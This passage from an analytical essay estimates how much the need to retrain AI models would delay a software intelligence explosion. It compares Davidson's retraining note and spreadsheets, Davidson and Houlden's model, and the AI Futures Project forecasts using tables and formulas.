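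| Distillation into a smaller model | Only for the small model | Length of the small model's training |
| New network design, learning method or pretraining data | Mostly yes | Weeks to months |

About half of software improvement may come from methods that don't require a new training run. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that, each year, post-training enhancements improved language models by the same amount as 3 times the training compute would have, and more efficient training algorithms by the same amount as 2.8 times the compute. So even if new pretraining methods had no effect between runs, software would still improve at about half its usual speed, at least for a while. The gains from post-training might shrink quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

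Continued training is a middle case, in which the developer continues pretraining an existing model using whichever new methods are compatible with its parameters. The model keeps the benefit of its earlier training, and each new day of training adds more than the last because the methods have improved. But a new network design is hard to adopt and early flaws may persist, as with a run upgraded midway.

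### Five doublings become six

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate the delay. Davidson calls it a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods. He assumes that AI already does all AI research, and measures acceleration by $N$, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. His best guess for $N$ is five, but he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

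That figure leaves out training. Davidson adds it as a second step, so each new generation of AI needs research and then a training run. For overall progress to go twice as fast, both steps must take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. To halve the run, the developer uses a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the original amount.

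Suppose a generation takes 12 months of research and three months of training. If the developer never shortened its runs, five doublings would cut the cycle from 15 months to nine, and five more would cut it to six, but it could never fall below three. If the developer used one doubling in six to shorten runs, the cycle would fall to 7.5 months after six doublings and 3.75 after 12, with no lower limit.

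Davidson concludes that retraining makes the acceleration take about 20% longer, and a simple calculation gives the same figure. If one software doubling in six goes to shorter training runs, only five sixths of software progress makes the AI more capable, so reaching any given capability takes 6/5 as long. In general, if $N$ doublings make the AI more capable for each one that shortens runs, retraining adds $1/N$ to the time. That is 10% if $N$ is ten, 50% if it is two and 100% if it is one, which is why Davidson finds that retraining matters most in the scenarios with the fastest acceleration.

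The slowdown may be nearer 30%, because halving a run probably uses up more than one software doubling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, count software as having doubled when it improves as much as it would if the developer could run twice as many copies of its AI. They estimate that a twofold gain in training efficiency is worth about two such doublings, half a doubling of which comes from the model needing less compute to run. A developer that uses the gain to shorten its run keeps that half doubling but gives up the other one and a half. With $N$ at five, the explosion would then take (5 + 1.5)/5, or 1.3, times as long.

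Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion by adding up the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes a fraction $k$ of the time of the one before, all the runs together take

$$\frac{2 \text{ months}}{1 - k}$$

however many there are. That is 20 months if $k$ is 0.9 and eight months if it is 0.75. Davidson's theoretical model implies a value for $k$, because it halves the run for every five doublings of capability. If each new model were one doubling better than the last, $k$ would be 0.87 and the runs would take about 15 months. If each were ten times better, $k$ would be 0.63 and they would take about five. Fewer, larger steps therefore save training time, but the AI systems doing the research would be out of date for longer.

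This works only if runs can keep getting shorter while progress keeps accelerating. Eth and Davidson warn that a developer might not manage both, because efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to train better models.

### The spreadsheet models

Davidson also built two spreadsheets, which give much longer delays. Both start when a developer finishes training the first AI that can do all AI research. That training run takes 100 days and uses 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about once a month, which Davidson estimates is about ten times today's pace.

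In the spreadsheet without retraining, the whole training cluster does research and every improvement takes effect at once. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half of the cluster does research and half keeps training the AI. The AI's research productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train it. Higher productivity leads to better algorithms, so the next day of training adds more effective compute.

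The second loop starts slowly because new training adds to 100 days of work already done by the full cluster. In Davidson's table, effective compute reaches 1.6 times its starting level by day 60, 2.5 times by day 100 and 13 times by day 200. His text gives larger gains, more than threefold by day 100 and a hundredfold by day 200, so the table and text may come from different versions of the spreadsheet.

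Davidson measures how long software takes to reach infinity. Real software would reach some limit first, but the measure is useful for comparison. The table gives his results in months and adds a column for a cluster that does half as much research and has no retraining delay. Halving research throughout doubles every time, so that column is twice the one before it.

| $N$ | First software doubling | No retraining | No retraining, half the research | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
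|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 6 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining lengthens the explosion about threefold after a 100-day first run and about twofold after a 30-day one. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research, but much more plausible if they have fallen to a month or less. (He labels $N$ differently above his 30-day results, but only the definition used here fits the numbers.)

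Most of the twofold delay comes from splitting the cluster. In two of the three 30-day cases, retraining causes no more delay than halving the research would, so waiting for new models adds almost no time. With a 100-day run, the wait multiplies the time by a further 1.6 to 1.8.

The theoretical model and the spreadsheets disagree because they start with different run lengths. In the theoretical model, the developer halves the length of its training runs every time the pace of progress doubles, so by the time progress is ten times as fast as today, a 100-day run has shrunk to about ten days. The spreadsheets reach the same pace with runs still at 100 days, as if AI had taken over the research too suddenly for the developer to adjust. Davidson therefore expects retraining to cause more delay if AI capabilities jump suddenly than if they rise gradually.

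The change so far looks more gradual, because progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled in speed while people still directed the research. Developers would also have reason to shorten their runs in advance, since at monthly doubling the longest worthwhile run is only about 42 days. If they do, the 30-day column is probably a better guide than the 100-day one.

### Starting from scratch

Davidson's theoretical model assumes that each new AI is trained from scratch, but in his spreadsheet the AI keeps everything it has learned and new training adds to it. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written for Epoch AI, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every new AI is trained from scratch, but gives no results for it.

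A simpler calculation gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every 30 days regardless of what the AI does, and half the cluster is available for training. In continued training, each operation is counted at the efficiency of the newest methods. A run from scratch uses the methods known on its first day, and its best length is about 43 days according to the ceiling formula, assuming chips don't improve. The table gives effective compute as a multiple of the original model's.

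| Day | Davidson's spreadsheet | Continued training, steady progress | Best run from scratch, steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 13 | 23 | 8 |

A model trained from scratch would not match the original until about day 110. After that it would stay behind the continuously trained model by a factor of about 2.7, or six weeks of progress at this pace. In a real feedback loop the delay would be longer, because until day 110 the AI systems doing the research would improve only through changes that don't require a new training run.

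Continued training would probably do worse than the table suggests. Some new methods can't be applied to an existing model, so some of its later training would be less efficient than the calculation assumes. A developer could also keep improving its current model while training a new one on other chips, but each would then get less compute.

### What the estimates take for granted

Davidson says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers cannot spread training over enough chips. In his theoretical model, however, runs get shorter because they need less compute, so the same chips finish them sooner. Updates must happen in sequence, which limits how short a run can get. At one second per update, a run like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's would take five days. Cutting a run from 100 days to five means halving its length 4.3 times, which takes about 26 software doublings at six per halving.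 Davidson and Houlden assume that software could double 24 to 64 times after AI takes over the research, before reaching its limits. Updates would therefore limit run length only late in the explosion, or even later if better algorithms needed fewer updates.

The split between research and training matters more. Davidson's theoretical model runs research and training in sequence, although he notes that in reality they overlap. His spreadsheet lets them overlap but makes them share the cluster that trained the AI, and a frontier laboratory has many more chips than that. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If the training cluster were a tenth of all research chips, using half of it for training would take only 5% of the researchers' compute, and most of the twofold delay from splitting would disappear. But research would then run further ahead of training,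 so waiting for new models would cause more delay. The total delay would probably still be less than threefold.

Retraining also matters less if algorithms improve more slowly at the start. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. If progress at Anthropic sped up by between 1.9 and 3.2 times, as the last section estimated, efficiency there now doubles every 2.4 to 4 months, so Davidson's monthly doubling is much faster than anything measured. If efficiency doubled every three months, a 100-day run would take up the same share of the explosion as a 33-day run does at monthly doubling. Retraining would then slow the explosion about twofold, though the whole process would take three times as long as it would with 33-day runs and monthly doubling.

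In the spreadsheet, the AI researchers' output rises in proportion to their productivity, so experiments never limit it. If a shortage of experiment compute slowed research, progress would be slower with or without retraining, and training would account for a smaller share of the delay. Shorter training runs might then be less valuable than more chips for experiments.

Data could be a more serious problem, because retraining is when a model learns about new methods. According to a later Forethought post on data bottlenecks, today's models understand the transformer from millions of explanations and code examples that people wrote. No such material exists for a method that AI systems invented last month. To teach the next model to use it, the AI systems would have to write many varied examples, which takes compute.

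The post also predicts that data quality will become harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts, because developers could no longer raise it by collecting expert work. Both problems would slow progress, but progress would still accelerate, because every later step would be slowed by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, the whole explosion would take 50% longer.

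Some better algorithms work only at larger scale, and this is a bigger obstacle to an intelligence explosion than retraining. According to the post, the explosion might never begin if progress would be half as fast with a fixed amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gains they could explain depended on scale.

### Davidson and Houlden's later estimate

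Five months after the retraining note, Davidson and Houlden published a fuller model. It holds compute constant and starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume software recently doubled every three months and that this AI speeds up this doubling 2 to 32 times, with a median of eight. At the median, software initially doubles about every 11 days.

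Progress then accelerates if $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles, is above 1. They start with 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, and raise it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and post-training adds gains. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find algorithms suited to ever larger clusters, and to 1.2 because returns shrink as software nears its limits. The cut from 3 to 1.7 already covers much of the scale problem in the data post, so halving $r$ again would count that part twice.

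A second number, $p$, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the developer instantly doubles its research labour. The two give $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

| Case | $r$ | $p$ | $N$ | Extra time from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median values | 1.2 | 0.3 | 20 | 5% |
| Median $r$ among cases where progress accelerates | 1.9 | 0.3 | 7 | 14% |
| Their worked example, the source of "five doublings" | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 18% |
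| Fastest acceleration in their range | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 43% |

The last column uses the $1/N$ rule and leaves out the fall in $r$ as software improves. With their median values, retraining would add only about 5%, because progress would accelerate so slowly that there would be plenty of time to shorten runs.

To include retraining in their simulations, Davidson and Houlden replaced $N$ with $N + 1$ and ran them again. The table shows how often AI made a given amount of progress within a year or within four months. Progress is measured in years at the recent pace.

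| Progress | In a year, without retraining | In a year, with retraining | In four months, without retraining | In four months, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 57% | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 19% | 12% | 14% |

Retraining seems to make rapid progress slightly more likely, but the differences are almost too small to be meaningful. The paper's main results, from the same model without retraining, give 57% and 18% for the first column, so some figures shift by a point between sets of simulations. Retraining could in principle cause a small rise, because progress slows from the start in the roughly 40% of simulations where $r$ is below 1. In those, the developer can let its runs grow longer again and put the efficiency it no longer needs for shortening runs into better models, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

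This result assumes that runs have already shortened in line with the faster pace, so it does not settle the question. Davidson and Houlden say that their initial speed-up already accounts for training time. The AI researchers whose survey answers they used may have allowed for it, but the economic formula behind one of their other estimates has no term for training. At the median speed-up, about nine software doublings would occur during a 100-day run. If runs were still that long on the first day, the spreadsheet's two- or threefold delay would be a better guide to the first few months than the simulations.

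$r$ is also uncertain. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial chance that $r$ is above 1 for language models too, but calls the data weak and the models used to estimate $r$ poorly specified. This uncertainty affects the speed of the explosion far more than the choice between five and six doublings does.

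### Training time in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* with a separate forecast of how fast progress would go once AI could do all the coding. That forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), first estimates how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help or more training compute, then simulates how much AI would speed that up. The estimated speed-up rises from 5 times for an AI that can do any coding task in AI research, to 25 times for one that matches the best human researcher, to 250 times for one far beyond that.

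This calculation does not account for training time separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software partly because developers can apply better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs, but the training itself still takes time. If their human-only estimates include 100-day runs, a 25-fold speed-up would shorten each run to four days, and a 250-fold speed-up to about ten hours. Their median time for the final step, from an AI far better than any human researcher to one far better than people at every cognitive task, is about two months. That is shorter than one of today's three-month runs, so the final step would require much shorter runs or improvements that don't need a new run.

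They do consider training compute when they discuss the skills the coding AI lacks compared with the best human researcher. They give a 30% chance that these skills would take more compute to train than the coding AI did, in which case better algorithms would have to make up the difference. They give another 25% chance that the skills would need new training environments but not more compute, in which case more RL on an existing model might be enough.

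Davidson and Houlden, whose model compresses the progress less, put the chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median at about 20%. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to slower forecasts that measures of efficiency miss jumps to new abilities, and they use a higher $r$ of about 4. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, an $r$ of 4 with $p$ at 0.3 gives an $N$ of 4.4, so retraining would lengthen the explosion by about 23%. The choice of $r$ therefore affects the speed of the explosion much more than it affects the extra time from retraining.

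AI Futures (2025) replaced this forecast in December with a single model of progress before and after automation. In its last stage, AI has made human researchers obsolete, and progress depends on two opposing effects, as new ideas become harder to find but the AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill AI Futures calls research taste. Improvements in coding matter less and less because the developer runs short of compute for experiments.

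The new model's outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that fades until the developer gets more compute. With Eli Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own forecast raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip production. A developer could fit four consecutive three-month training runs into one year and twelve into three, so retraining would constrain the one-year forecast much more.
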